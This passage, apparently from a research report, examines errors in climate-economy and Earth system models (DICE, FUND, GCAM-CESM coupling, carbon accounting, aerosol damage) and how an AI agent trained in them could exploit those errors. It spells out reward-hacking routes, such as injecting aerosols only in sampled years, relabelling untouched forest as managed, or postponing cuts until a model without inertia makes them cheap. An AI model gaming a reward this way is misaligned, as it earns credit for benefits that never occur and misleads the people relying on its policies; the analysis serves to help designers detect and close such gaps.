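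Mattauch and colleagues had examined that extension, which takes its carbon cycle from Golosov and colleagues, and found that its response to a pulse was even further from the benchmark than the main model's. Both observations can be true, because a module may misrepresent the warming from each tonne and still lead to nearly the right price path. The price path matters more for training an agent, but it may no longer be nearly right if the target or the interest rate changes.

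The near-zero price until 2075 came from the simpler carbon cycle, and neither the replacement module nor Lemoine and Rudik's own extension supports it. The mathematics still holds, since an optimiser should use inertia wherever it exists. The 42% saving may also hold, if it is measured against a planner who never lets carbon dioxide exceed its long-run limit. Such a planner ignores the real lag between concentration and temperature and so cuts emissions too early. But that saving is no reason to set the price below the Hotelling path for a fixed total of emissions. Dietz and Venmans (2017) also derive the simple Hotelling rule for minimising abatement costs, once the model includes saturating carbon sinks and does not exaggerate the delay. This support is only partly independent, because Venmans and Rezai both co-wrote the comment and the DICE comparison.

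The slow modules in DICE biased the optimum by making the carbon price too low, but the optimiser would have cut emissions gradually with or without the error. Lemoine and Rudik's main policy is much closer to an exploit. It saves money because of the delay, and correcting the module removes most of its advantage over earlier cuts. An ordinary solver maximising welfare or minimising cost produced both results, so neither requires an intention to cheat.

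A strict temperature limit also makes the error more serious. In the welfare version of DICE, a policy that emits somewhat too much loses a little welfare. With a 2 °C limit, the simulator would record that an agent had met the target at low cost when its policy would in fact exceed the limit. The saving would be large compared with genuine improvements, because decades without emission cuts are far cheaper than any other option. A learning agent could probably find this policy as easily as a solver did, since it mainly involves waiting to cut emissions.

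Peer review did not catch the error either. The *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, published the article even though climate scientists had known for about ten years that warming follows emissions closely. The article presented the use of inertia as a discovery about climate policy. A person reviewing an agent's policy could make the same mistake, because the explanation for the strategy is sensible except for its physics.

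### Emission cuts that cost the same whatever came before

In DICE, the cost of cutting emissions depends on the date and the size of the cut, but not on what anyone did earlier. On a given date, a 60% cut costs the same whether the world has spent 30 years building wind farms or is just starting. *Modeling myths* (Grubb, Wieners and Yang, 2021) calls this assumption temporal independence and argues that the evidence contradicts it.

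The formula for the cost of cutting emissions in DICE-2016 favours waiting in two ways. First, cuts become cheaper over time even if nobody invests in clean energy, because technology in the model improves by 0.5% a year and the carbon intensity of output initially falls by 1.5% a year. If both rates held for 30 years, the same percentage cut would take about 45% less of world output. Second, the formula adds no extra cost for cutting emissions quickly, so the optimiser can delay cuts without making the later transition more expensive for being rushed. In the standard run, emissions rise until 2050 and reach zero only in 2130.

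Real energy systems change slowly, and their costs respond to investment. Grubb and colleagues estimate that major transitions take 20 to 40 years, though some have gone faster. French nuclear power grew from 1% to 25% of the country's energy mix in ten years. The price of solar power fell by a factor of five in the decade after 2010 as countries installed more of it, and soon dropped below what forecasters in 2011 and 2012 had expected for 2030. German subsidies for early renewables cost over a hundred billion dollars but helped make later installations cheaper everywhere.

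To see what this does to the best policy, Grubb and colleagues replaced the cost module of DICE with one that also charges for the speed of change. In the notation used earlier for DICE, the cost as a share of output becomes

Λ = θ · [(1 − v) · μ^2.6 + v · (N^2.6 / 3.6) · (dμ/dt)^2.6]

Here μ is the control rate and N is the normal length of a transition, set at 30 years. The parameter v, called pliability, is the share of the cost that depends on the speed of change instead of the level of the cut. The formula is the same as DICE's when v = 0. At v = 1, the world pays for the transition once, and clean energy then costs no more than fossil fuel.

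If θ is 11% of output, its 2020 value in DICE-2023, a steady 30-year transition at v = 1 would cost about 3% of output a year and nothing afterwards. A five-year transition would cost more than three times world output in each of those years. Under the original formula, removing all emissions never costs more than 11% of output, however suddenly it happens. The speed limit on the control rate in DICE-2023 prevents such jumps but leaves out the benefit of early investment.

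The new module raised optimal initial spending on emission cuts from 0.055% of world output to about 0.3%. Warming stayed below 2.3 °C, whereas it reaches 3 °C in 2100 in the standard model. When Grubb and colleagues also tripled the damage from warming, initial spending rose to 1% of output and warming stayed below 2 °C.

Part of this change comes from an assumption about total cost. If θ stays constant, a steady 30-year transition costs the same at v = 0 and v = 1. After the transition, the original formula still adds a cost for clean energy every year, while the new one adds none. The swap therefore changes the timing of emission cuts and also makes them much cheaper in the long run. Grubb and colleagues believe the true value of v lies between 0.5 and 1, but they describe this as a contention for further research.

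Other ways of modelling innovation give different answers. In an earlier version of DICE in which research spending lowers carbon intensity, Nordhaus found slower emission cuts than in the standard model. Goulder and Mathai showed in 2000 that when research lowers costs, the optimal policy is to wait for the cheaper technology. When costs fall through use instead, theory alone doesn't settle whether to start cutting emissions sooner, although their numerical example favoured doing so. Nordhaus has also warned that a correlation between installed capacity and falling costs doesn't prove that one caused the other. The direction of this error is therefore less certain than that of the climate delay.

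Larger IAMs already include the lifetimes of power plants and limits on how fast new technologies spread. In one of them, IMACLIM-R, a strict climate target lowers consumption by around 5% in the first few decades, after which better infrastructure raises it. Many of these models can also represent learning from use, but Grubb and colleagues report that most of the runs in IPCC assessments had this feature switched off. Modellers did this for practical reasons. At Grubb's institute, for example, a version of the TIAM energy model with learning was so unstable and slow that researchers stopped using it. Anyone building a training environment would also need many fast runs, so they might remove learning too, even though it is the feature that rewards early action.

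An agent could exploit the error in DICE by postponing emissions cuts. The gain is large early on because the optimal effort differs fivefold between the two versions. Past prices can show that a cost forecast was wrong, but it is hard to tell from them what would have happened with less investment. Even the visible errors were not steadily corrected. Grubb and colleagues found that successive versions of DICE lowered the projected cost of removing ten billion tonnes in 2030 by two-thirds, but the 2016 version raised it again while solar prices were falling.

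If the agent cuts emissions gradually, its policy looks more like a biased optimum than an exploit. The policy becomes an exploit if the agent waits for decades and then removes all emissions in a few years, because that plan is affordable only in a model without inertia.

### Carbon removal late in the century

Allowing carbon removal in a model also favours delaying emissions cuts. If warming depends on total emissions, a tonne emitted now and removed in 2100 has almost no effect on the final temperature. The optimiser can therefore replace an expensive cut today with a later removal, and discounting lowers the present cost of that removal. Suppose that removing a tonne will cost $300 in 75 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the present cost is about $8, so the optimiser would choose the later removal over any cut that costs more than $8 a tonne today. At 1%, the present cost is $142.

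The standard DICE formula treats carbon removal as a control rate above 100%, on the same cost curve as ordinary emissions cuts. *Optimal Climate Policy with Negative Emissions* (2023), a working paper from EDHEC-Risk Climate Impact Institute, replaces this with separate costs for cutting emissions and removing carbon, drawn from the IPCC's 2022 report. In the resulting optimum, annual carbon removal peaks at about the amount of carbon dioxide the world now emits each year, which is more than 36 billion tonnes going by the 2020 emissions in the runs of Dietz and colleagues.

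The paper treats this as a policy finding, arguing that removal must play a very important part because the costs reflect the latest scientific information. If those costs hold at that scale, relying on removal is justified. But nobody has run carbon removal at anything near that scale, so past data can't confirm the costs. Grubb and colleagues cite other work that describes depending on removal after delayed action as potentially risky.

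Discounting also hides the error from the agent. If the removal in the example really cost $900 a tonne, its present cost at 5% would be only $23, so a threefold error in the most important assumption would change the score by $15 a tonne. If removal on that scale turned out to be impossible, the extra carbon would stay in the air, and by then it would be too late to make the earlier cuts.

The climate module also matters for plans that exceed a temperature target and later return to it, because they depend on how the carbon cycle behaves as the temperature falls. Rickels (2021) argues that judging such plans requires accurate carbon and climate dynamics, and compares the original DICE module with FaIR for this purpose.

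An agent can use the assumption in any environment that lets its policy rely on future carbon removal, and it gains most when the discount rate is high and the target applies only at the end of the century. Whether that policy is an exploit depends on a cost that nobody can yet measure. Designers can limit how much the policy relies on removal by capping the control rate, as Barrage and Nordhaus do in DICE-2023, but a cap would also stop an agent from using removal that turned out to work.

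## What is lost or miscounted between modules

The slow climate module and the cost formula in DICE were each wrong on their own. Modules that work well separately can also produce a wrong score together if one passes on less than the next needs, or if the two define the same quantity differently. Researchers have found such errors by following a quantity, such as forest area or heat, from one module to the next and checking whether all of it arrives.

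### Forests that never reached the climate model

For the IPCC's reports of 2013 and 2014, modellers used four IAMs to write scenarios of emissions and land use up to 2100, and climate scientists ran them through Earth system models. One scenario, RCP4.5, stabilises radiative forcing at 4.5 watts per square metre. It came from GCAM, one of the four IAMs, which makes forest profitable by pricing the carbon in plants and soil. The scenario includes almost 11 million square kilometres of new forest by 2100, more than the area of Canada.

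Di Vittorio, Chini and colleagues (2014) found in *From land use to land cover* that CESM, a widely used Earth system model, included only 22% of this forest.

The rest went missing because GCAM's scenario describes land use (what people do with land), while CESM needs land cover (which plants grow on it). Only GCAM's cropland and pasture areas were passed on, so CESM received no instruction to plant trees. The next program, GLM, spread these areas over a global grid, and then another, the land use translator, converted them into CESM's 16 types of vegetation and bare ground. Where cropland shrank, the translator filled the space with the mix of trees, shrubs and grass that would grow there naturally. CESM has no pasture type, so the translator limited pasture losses to places where forest could grow naturally, and filled those with a mix as well.

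Almost all of GCAM's cropland change carried over to CESM, so checking crops alone would have revealed no problem. But GCAM's pasture shrank by 4.7 million square kilometres, while grass and shrubs in CESM expanded by 1.1 million.

The researchers then joined the three models into one system and ran it from 2005 to 2040. In the first run, they passed GCAM's forest area to GLM. In the second, they also changed the translator so that trees grow on land no longer used for crops or pasture.

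| Run | New forest in GCAM (million km²) | Share that reached GLM | Share that reached CESM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard one-way transfer, 2005–2100 | 10.98 | 56% | 22% |
| Direct coupling, old translator, 2015–2040 | 7.73 | 84% | 17% |
| Direct coupling, new translator, 2015–2040 | 7.71 | about 84% | 66% |

GLM's 84% came partly from halving the threshold density of plant matter that counts as forest, which made its total forest area much too large. The change did not affect CESM, because the old translator still ignored forest area. With the new translator, vegetation gained 19 billion tonnes more carbon by 2040, and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose 8 parts per million less. By a rough extrapolation, the complete forest would lower carbon dioxide in 2100 by 36 parts per million. CESM's figure for that year was 610, against about 540 in the scenario, so the missing trees could explain about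 half of the excess.

Di Vittorio and colleagues didn't train an agent, but their results suggest what one would learn. An agent deciding how much forest to plant would get full credit for the forest if its reward came from GCAM's land accounts, but only about 22% if its reward came from CESM's climate, because the rest of the forest has no effect on the simulated climate. Under the CESM reward, a project that prevents $100 of climate damage would appear to prevent $22, assuming that every project loses the same share. If the project costs $30, the agent would reject it, and the world would lose a net benefit of $70.

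Real trees absorb carbon whether or not a translator records them, so the climate-based reward has the larger error in forest area. But the land accounts are easier to exploit. GCAM assumes that using enough water and fertiliser to get the expected growth is worth the cost, and most of the forest that the new translator added to CESM is on grassland and shrubland where little forest would grow naturally. An agent could plant trees on cheap, dry land and get credit for carbon they would never store.

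Carbon accounts also leave out how much sunlight the land reflects. Forest usually absorbs more sunlight than pasture because it is darker, especially when there is snow on the ground. Di Vittorio and colleagues cite an experiment in which two carbon taxes led to very different land use. Both met the forcing target of 4.5 watts per square metre in GCAM, but in an Earth system model their forcing differed by 1 watt per square metre because the land reflected different amounts of light. With the climate sensitivity of DICE-2023, that difference amounts to almost 0.8 °C of warming in the long run. An agent that counted only greenhouse gases would have no reason to prefer the cooler option.

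The repair creates a new loophole. The new translator adds trees wherever farmland disappears, regardless of what GCAM planned for the land. An agent scored on climate could therefore abandon pasture and gain a forest without paying to plant it. Di Vittorio and colleagues warn that their changes are specific to RCP4.5 and might need altering for other scenarios, and a learning agent would probably depart from RCP4.5 in its first few runs.

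Other Earth system models left out different amounts of the same planned forest. In HadGEM2-ES, forest area grew by 11% instead of the 24% in GCAM, while MPI-ESM gained 77% of the planned area. The value an agent learned to place on planting forest would therefore depend on which model its designers connected.

### A newer coupling with a return path

One-way transfer also leaves out feedback from the climate, so farms and energy use in the scenario don't respond to the climate they help create. A research summary on Newswise, a press-release service, describes a model that includes this feedback. In that model, higher carbon dioxide raised crop yields, which lowered crop prices and reduced the conversion of forest to cropland.

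*E3SM-GCAM* (Di Vittorio, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) built such a loop into E3SM, the US Department of Energy's Earth system model. Every five years, E3SM passes the productivity of its vegetation to GCAM, which then projects land use and carbon dioxide emissions for the next five years. The new system tracks pasture, and its developers adjusted the rules for converting land until forest changes in the two models roughly matched for one scenario.

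The remaining mismatch in forest changes is only about 1% of E3SM's forest area, but it is large compared with the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Switching on the return path increased forest area in both models, and the increase was 153% larger in E3SM than in GCAM. One reason is that E3SM starts with 67% more forest and receives changes as fractions of grid cells instead of areas. The old coupling lost most of the planned forest, whereas the new one exaggerates this response two and a half times. An agent learns from the difference its actions make, so the 153% gap in the response matters more for its training than a mismatch of 1% of forest area.

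Some connections between E3SM and GCAM are still missing. According to E3SM's *10 Years in the Making* (2025), users must first run GCAM alone to supply inputs such as aerosol emissions, which then stay fixed during the coupled run. If an agent closed coal plants in the coupled model, the climate would respond to the lower carbon dioxide but not to the loss of the plants' cooling aerosols. Hotter weather also does not yet raise demand for air conditioning in GCAM, so the model leaves out the extra electricity cost of cooling in a warmer world. The developers propose to add this link.

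### One forest in two sets of accounts

Carbon can also be miscounted when two groups count the same forest differently. Under the Paris Agreement, governments report their emissions in national inventories, and analysts compare the governments' pledges with pathways from IAMs. *Critical adjustment of land mitigation pathways for assessing countries' climate progress* (Grassi, Stehfest and colleagues, 2021) found that the IAMs' estimate of land emissions for 2005 to 2015 was 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year higher than the inventories'. *Aligning climate scenarios to emissions inventories shifts global benchmarks* (Gidden, Gasser and colleagues, 2023) put the gap at 4.4 billion tonnes a year, plus or minus 1 billion, for 2000 to 2020.

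IAMs attribute a change in forest carbon to people only if people cause it directly, by clearing, harvesting or regrowing forest. Inventories include all the carbon that managed land absorbs, even when the cause is faster growth from extra carbon dioxide in the air, because forest measurements can't separate that effect from the direct ones. Governments also use a much wider definition of managed forest. IAMs typically count forests that supply timber, while the inventory rules include land with "production, ecological or social functions", which may cover parks. Under the inventory definition, about three billion of the world's roughly four billion hectares of forest are managed.

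Each method is internally consistent, and the amount of carbon in the air is the same in both, but combining them causes errors. Grassi and colleagues calculate that switching to the inventory method lowers the remaining greenhouse gas budget by 120 billion tonnes for a 1.5 °C limit and by 192 billion for 2 °C, or 12 to 13%. If designers took the budget from IAM pathways but measured the agent's emissions by inventory rules, the agent could exceed the true budget by that much and still receive full reward.

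An agent that could choose which land counts as managed could increase its reward much more easily. Grassi and colleagues estimate that forests with signs of human activity, their stand-in for managed forest, provide about 70% of the forest sink caused by environmental change. If that 70% roughly equals the gap of 5.5 billion tonnes, the other 30% is about 2 billion tonnes a year. An agent rewarded for lower inventory emissions could claim this credit by relabelling untouched forest as managed, at no cost and with no effect on the atmosphere. The inventory rules require governments to apply their definitions consistently over time, so the simulator would need the same restriction.

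Inventory credit also grows when carbon dioxide rises, because the gas fertilises plants. Gidden and colleagues recalculated 914 of the IPCC's pathways with an emulator of the land carbon cycle. By mid-century, land removes about twice as much carbon under current policies as in the 1.5 °C and 2 °C pathways. An agent rewarded only for carbon removed on managed land would therefore earn more reward when emissions are high. If the reward also penalised every tonne emitted, the extra plant growth would offset only part of the penalty, because land takes up only part of each tonne.

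In the 1.5 °C pathways, the difference between the two methods approaches zero in the 2050s or 2060s, and by 2100 land becomes a net source of emissions in about a quarter of them. An agent that reached net zero early with the help of this sink might later rise back above net zero without increasing its own emissions.

Scoring temperature instead of reported emissions avoids the problem. Gidden and colleagues point out that climate models include all of these flows, however they are labelled, so each pathway leads to the same warming under both methods. Environments with several regions, such as RICE-N, where one region's exports are another's imports, need similar accounting checks.

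### One temperature for every kind of damage

A reward based on temperature has a different weakness. DICE passes a single temperature to its damage module to represent heat, changes in rainfall, rising seas and all other climate harms. This is reasonable as long as the harms increase together, as they do when carbon dioxide causes most of the warming. They would no longer change together if reflective aerosols, tiny particles that send sunlight back into space, were added to the upper atmosphere.

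In DICE-2023, aerosols that offset 3.93 watts per square metre would eventually cancel all the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the damage would fall from 3.1% of output to zero. But ocean acidification, which DICE leaves out, would remain, and rainfall wouldn't return to its old pattern, because sunlight and carbon dioxide affect it differently.

The damage module also ignores how fast the temperature changes. Aerosols fall out of the air within a few years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so if an aerosol programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly. Suppose that aerosols offset 2 watts per square metre and hold warming at 1.5 °C. If the programme stops, the temperature equations of DICE-2023 give about 0.64 °C of extra warming in the first five years, more than six times the recent rate of 0.2 °C a decade. Annual damage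 doubles from 0.8% to 1.6% of output. DICE would calculate the same 1.6% if the warming had taken 30 years, enough time for farmers and ecosystems to adapt.

Economists have let optimisers use aerosols for solar geoengineering in several models. Moreno-Cruz, Wagner and Keith (2017), in *An Economic Anatomy of Optimal Climate Policy*, found that this led to higher emissions, lower temperatures and greater welfare. Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh (2017), in *Solar geoengineering, uncertainty, and the price of carbon*, found that the optimal policy cuts emissions by up to eight percentage points less and has a carbon price up to 15% lower than in models without aerosols. They describe aerosols as an imperfect substitute for emission cuts. In a model that counted only the damage from temperature, aerosols would be a nearly perfect substitute, and the main limit on their use would be their cost.

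The result also depends on the rules for using aerosols. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Solar Geoengineering*, by the same three economists, reports that the possibility of a climate tipping point can double the optimal amount of aerosols. If the rules allow aerosols only after the climate has passed the tipping point, the optimiser cuts emissions more to avoid reaching it.

Researchers disagree more about what happens if the programme fails. *The economics (or lack thereof) of aerosol geoengineering* (Goes, Keller and Tuana, 2009) is an early analysis. As Bickel and Agrawal describe the full version from 2011, replacing emission cuts entirely with aerosols failed a cost-benefit test over a wide range of assumptions about the chance that someone would abort the programme and the damage that the aerosols themselves would cause. Bickel and Agrawal changed the conditions under which the world would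 use aerosols and found that aerosols might pass the test in many of the same scenarios.

*Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, 2026) argues that earlier economic assessments had no formal way to price the damage from a sudden stop to SRM, including any disasters that very fast warming might set off. Estrada cites other researchers who think safeguards could make the risk manageable. If they are right, leaving out this damage would mislead an agent less, but the simulator would still need to represent the safeguards and their cost.

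This fault would be the easiest in this section to exploit. An agent can exploit it as soon as it controls aerosols, and researchers have already given a trained agent that control. The simulated gain can be as large as the entire damage from warming. Past observations can't show how damage changes when temperature falls while carbon dioxide keeps rising, because that has not happened on a large scale. Some of the gain would be real, because a cooler planet avoids many harms, but the rest would be credit for avoiding harms that in fact remain.

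Adding aerosols to DICE would require separate damage terms for carbon dioxide, rainfall and the speed of warming. Belaia (2019) notes that earlier IAM studies had examined carbon removal and solar geoengineering separately, and extends DICE to include both, so that the optimiser can choose the order in which to use them alongside emission cuts.

### Leaks of heat, water and carbon

Modules in Earth system models exchange heat and water, among other quantities, and both should be conserved. *A Mass and Energy Conservation Analysis of Drift in the CMIP6 Ensemble* (Irving, Hobbs and colleagues, 2021) checked this in the two most recent generations of models, using control runs, which hold conditions at pre-industrial levels. In such a run, the heat that enters at the top of the atmosphere should closely match the heat that the ocean gains.

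In ACCESS-CM2, chosen as a typical model, 0.37 watts per square metre entered and the ocean gained 0.18, so about half of the heat disappeared. Several models lose more heat than the real planet is currently gaining, which is between 0.4 and 1.0 watts per square metre. The MIROC models lose about 3.5 watts per square metre overall, because an error of −41.5 in the ocean is mostly cancelled by one of +38 elsewhere.

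Some energy leaks come from the physics. Water is usually warmer when it evaporates from the ocean than when it returns as rain, so the ocean loses 0.15 to 0.30 watts per square metre, but most atmosphere models don't track the heat in their moisture. Other leaks exist only in the published data. ACCESS-CM2's reported heat flow into the ocean left out some of the heat involved in snowfall and in the freezing and melting of sea ice. Developers sometimes add a correction instead of removing the cause. E3SM's *Conservation of mass, energy, and water* lists an "energy fixer" that compensates for different definitions of energy in the atmosphere and ocean, and notes that the goal should be to remove it eventually.

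An agent probably couldn't exploit the heat leaks by changing emissions. Irving and colleagues cite earlier work showing that each model's leak stays about the same under different levels of forcing. Researchers can therefore measure the drift in a control run and subtract it, and most models then roughly conserve energy. They have to subtract it before applying the damage function, because that function makes a constant temperature error matter more on hotter paths. If a leak of 0.19 watts per square meter acted like a change in forcing, the temperature error would be about 0.15 °C.

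Water errors are harder to correct. In ACCESS-CM2, precipitation exceeds evaporation by enough to remove 1.5% of the atmosphere's water vapour every year, yet the amount of vapour hardly changes. Subtracting the drift doesn't fix this mismatch, and no model in the study had a good match between vapour and the flows that should control it. A reward based on rainfall or water supply would include this error. Forest planting and aerosols both affect evaporation, so an agent's actions might change the error, although the audit didn't test that.

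For carbon, the risk depends on which output the designers use. *Investigating carbon and nitrogen conservation in reported CMIP6 Earth system model data* (Tang, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in land carbon with the flows that should explain them. The reported net flow mostly agreed with the change in the carbon stock. In many models, however, the sum of the separate flows overstated the carbon entering the land by a cumulative 48 to 532 billion tonnes, depending on the model and experiment.

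Tang and colleagues think that the models conserve carbon but that the published data leave out or misreport some flows, such as emissions from fires and land-use change. An agent managing land would affect these flows. If its reward were calculated by adding up the separate flows, it could burn a forest to make room for crops without being penalized for the carbon released. A reward based on the carbon stock would remove the incentive to do this.

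### Modules with different time steps

E3SM's land and atmosphere models run in half-hour steps, while GCAM runs in five-year steps. The coupling software averages plant productivity over five years before passing it to GCAM. Averaging smooths out sudden jumps that could prevent GCAM from finding market prices, but a drought in the first year then can't affect GCAM's land allocation until the period ends. An agent that chose crops every year would face prices up to five years out of date.

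A coupling that doesn't average values over time could be much easier to exploit. Suppose an agent sets the amount of aerosol each year, while the climate module samples the forcing once every five years and applies that value to the whole period. The agent could inject aerosols only in the sampled year. It would then pay for one year of injections but be credited with five years of cooling, while the real planet would receive roughly a fifth of that cooling. DICE doesn't have this gap, because each of its decisions applies to a full five-year step. In other models, using the average forcing over the period would close the gap, and rerunning the learned policy with a shorter step would expose it.

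## Errors in damage functions found by audit and replication

Nothing limits the error in a damage function the way physics limits the error in a climate module. Economists estimate damage from crop yields, death rates and growth figures, and their estimates differ enough to change which climate policy is best. Van der Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta (2023), in *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, put the cost of 3 °C of warming at 10 to 12% of world output by 2100, against 3.1% in DICE-2023, and found that optimal warming is below 2 °C. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* put damage estimates from historical growth data into DICE and optimised again. The median optimal warming was slightly above 2 °C, and the results of the original DICE versions lay well outside the new likely range.

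Such disagreements don't show who is wrong, but in a few cases other researchers have traced a damage estimate to a specific weakness in the damage function, the code or the data.

### A curve stretched beyond its data

The DICE-2023 damage function starts from an estimated loss of 3.12% of output at 3 °C of warming. Barrage and Nordhaus get this figure by taking the 1.62% loss they say published studies imply, then adding 1% from a single study of tipping points and the 0.5% allowance for omitted harms. They extend the curve to other temperatures by assuming that losses rise with the square of warming, a choice they based on reviews of the literature. This gives a loss of 12.5% at 6 °C. With the same 3 °C estimate, the loss at 6 °C would be 25% if losses rose with the cube of warming and 50% if they rose with the fourth power.

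The economist Martin Weitzman examined what this choice does to the case for cutting emissions. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, began with the quadratic from the 2008 version of DICE, in which the share of consumption left after damage is

C(T) = 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)²]

He then added a term that hardly matters at low temperatures and dominates at high ones:

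C(T) = 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

The table compares the losses under both formulas with those in DICE-2023.

| Warming | DICE, 2008 version | DICE-2023 | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 3 °C | 2% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 4 °C | 4% | 5.5% | 9% |
| 5 °C | 6% | 8.7% | 25% |
| 6 °C | 8% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 26% | 50% | 99% |

Weitzman chose losses of 50% at 6 °C and 99% at 12 °C, then solved for the two numbers in the extra term that produce them, rather than estimating the term from data. He chose these losses for physical reasons. In one survey, 52 experts expected on average that about three of five major tipping points would occur at around 6 °C. At 11 to 12 °C, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill a person after about six hours of exposure. He admits that the function is artificial and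 writes that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations.

Present-day data can't show which of Weitzman's two formulas is right. At 1.5 °C of warming, they differ by less than 0.01% of output, which is too little to detect among the effects of recessions, wars and oil prices. Comparing hot countries with cold ones doesn't help much either. Weitzman notes that people live well in places 12 °C warmer than Yakutsk in Siberia, but this is little evidence of how they would live on a planet that had warmed by 12 °C on average. The world was last about 10 °C warmer than today during the Eocene, which ended 34 million years ago.

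Pooling published estimates has the same problem. *Few and not so far between*, a meta-analysis, found that duplicate estimates and omitted variables had made the relationship between temperature and damage look too flat. The size of this bias depended greatly on how the researchers treated speculative estimates for warming above 4 °C. Their preferred curve raised the social cost of carbon in DICE three- to fourfold.

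A damage curve that is too flat leads an agent to stop cutting emissions too early. Suppose that preventing each degree of warming costs 4% of output a year. The agent cuts emissions until the damage from one more degree falls to 4% of output, which happens at 5.8 °C on the DICE-2023 curve and 3.2 °C on Weitzman's. If Weitzman's curve is correct, an agent trained on DICE-2023 allows warming that destroys 44% of output. Limiting warming to 3.2 °C would have cost 14%, including the extra emission cuts, so the error costs 30% of output. If DICE-2023 is correct and the agent trained on Weitzman's curve, the error costs only about 2%.

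The 4% figure is invented. In DICE-2023 itself, emission cuts are cheap enough to keep optimal warming at 2.6 °C in 2100, within the calibrated range of 1 to 4 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus chose that range because their scenarios stay within it for the first hundred years. The error therefore matters most when an environment's designers have made cuts more expensive or given future damage less weight, because an agent might then settle beyond 4 °C through ordinary actions.

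Comparing models would not reliably reveal the flat curve. *Current Understanding of Economic Consequences of Climate Change* (Rising, 2024) reproduces a comparison by Diaz and Moore in which output losses at 4 °C are about 4% in both DICE and PAGE and about 1% in FUND. A designer who compared all three might conclude that DICE was already cautious.

### When the rarest outcomes decide the score

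In 2009 Weitzman made the more radical argument that the expected loss from climate change has no upper limit if the probability of extreme warming falls slowly enough as the warming gets worse. He called this the dismal theorem.

The formulas in Weitzman's 2012 paper show how this can happen. They treat the climate sensitivity S, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, as a random variable with a 50% chance of exceeding 3 °C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. He fitted three distributions to those two figures, and they differ mainly in how quickly the chance of higher values shrinks. It shrinks most slowly in the Pareto distribution, whose probability density falls as S^(−3.97).

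His utility function is proportional to −1/C², so welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In his damage function, consumption at high temperatures falls as T^(−6.75), so the loss of utility grows as T^13.5. Multiplying this by the probability density, which falls as T^(−4), gives T^9.5. Hotter outcomes therefore contribute ever more to the expected loss, which is infinite. The old quadratic also narrowly fails to give a finite expected loss, because its utility loss grows as T^4. With a lognormal distribution, whose tail shrinks faster, both expected losses are finite.

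Weitzman kept the welfare loss finite in the 2012 paper by capping warming at 18 °C "by fiat", which makes the cap one of the most important numbers in the model. His example assumes no damage for 150 years and an interest rate of 6%. If greenhouse gases stabilise at the equivalent of 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, his formulas with the Pareto tail imply a welfare loss equal to giving up about 86% of consumption for ever. Lowering the cap to 12 °C reduces the loss to about 24%.

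Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, which implies that society would sacrifice almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. He also argued that people can learn about a coming catastrophe and change course. In a 2012 paper, Weitzman disputed that they could do so in time. In one study he cites, carbon dioxide peaks at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stop, yet the concentration is still about 650 a century later and 500 after a thousand years.

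Nordhaus's objection to the utility function is strong, because people do accept small risks of death for modest gains. But it doesn't settle how much the worst outcome should count. The designer has to choose a figure, and a trained agent will act as if that figure were correct.

A learning agent can also miss rare outcomes because it estimates its expected reward from the runs it has experienced. With the lognormal tail and 750 parts per million, the chance of reaching 18 °C is about 0.01%, so an agent that practised in 1,000 random climates would probably never encounter that outcome. Its average score would look reassuring because the worst climates were missing. The agent's actions do affect the risk, since under all three distributions the chance of at least 6 °C rises from below 1% at 400 parts per million to around 40% at 1,000.

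### A near-division by zero in FUND

When a US government working group ran three models for its 2010 estimate of the social cost of carbon, FUND gave $6 a tonne, compared with $28 for DICE and $30 for PAGE (*Climate Damages in the FUND Model*, 2017). To find out why FUND's figure was so low, Ackerman and Munitz added software switches to the model that turned individual kinds of damage on and off (*Climate damages in the FUND model*, 2012).

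Frank Ackerman summarised the results in Grist, an environmental news outlet. The $6 was made up of $8 in extra heating and cooling costs, minus a $6 benefit to agriculture, plus $4 for everything else, including rising seas, storms, disease and extinctions.

The agricultural benefit came mainly from the fertilising effect of carbon dioxide. But the audit also found a fault in the formula for temperature. According to FUND's documentation, crop production in each region changes with warming as

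A(T) = δ₁ · T + δ₂ · T²

Two figures determine δ₁ and δ₂. One is B, the change in production at 3.2 °C of warming, and the other is T*, the best temperature for the region's farms. Solving for both gives

A(T) = B · (T² − 2 · T* · T) / (10.24 − 6.4 · T*)

The divisor is zero when T* is 1.6 °C. A parabola that starts at zero and peaks at 1.6 °C must return to zero at 3.2 °C, so it can't pass through the required point unless B is zero. For any other B, the formula makes the curve steeper without limit as T* approaches 1.6 °C.

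In a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn parameters, FUND drew T* at random. Suppose that B is a loss of 2%. The formula then gives these changes in production at the supposedly best temperature:

| Best temperature drawn | Change in production at that temperature |
|---|---|
| 1.0 °C | +0.5% |
| 1.5 °C | +7% |
| 1.59 °C | +79% |
| 1.61 °C | −81% |
| 1.7 °C | −9% |

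Above 1.6 °C the parabola turns upside down, so the "best" temperature becomes the worst one.

Ackerman and Munitz found that the formula came close to dividing by zero for high-probability values of the random parameter. They also found that the 95% range for the best temperature ran from 17 °C below current temperatures to 17 °C above, which isn't physically plausible. Ackerman writes in Grist that this range was for South America. If draws of the best temperature were normally distributed around today's temperature, about one in 110 would fall within 0.1 °C of the critical value.

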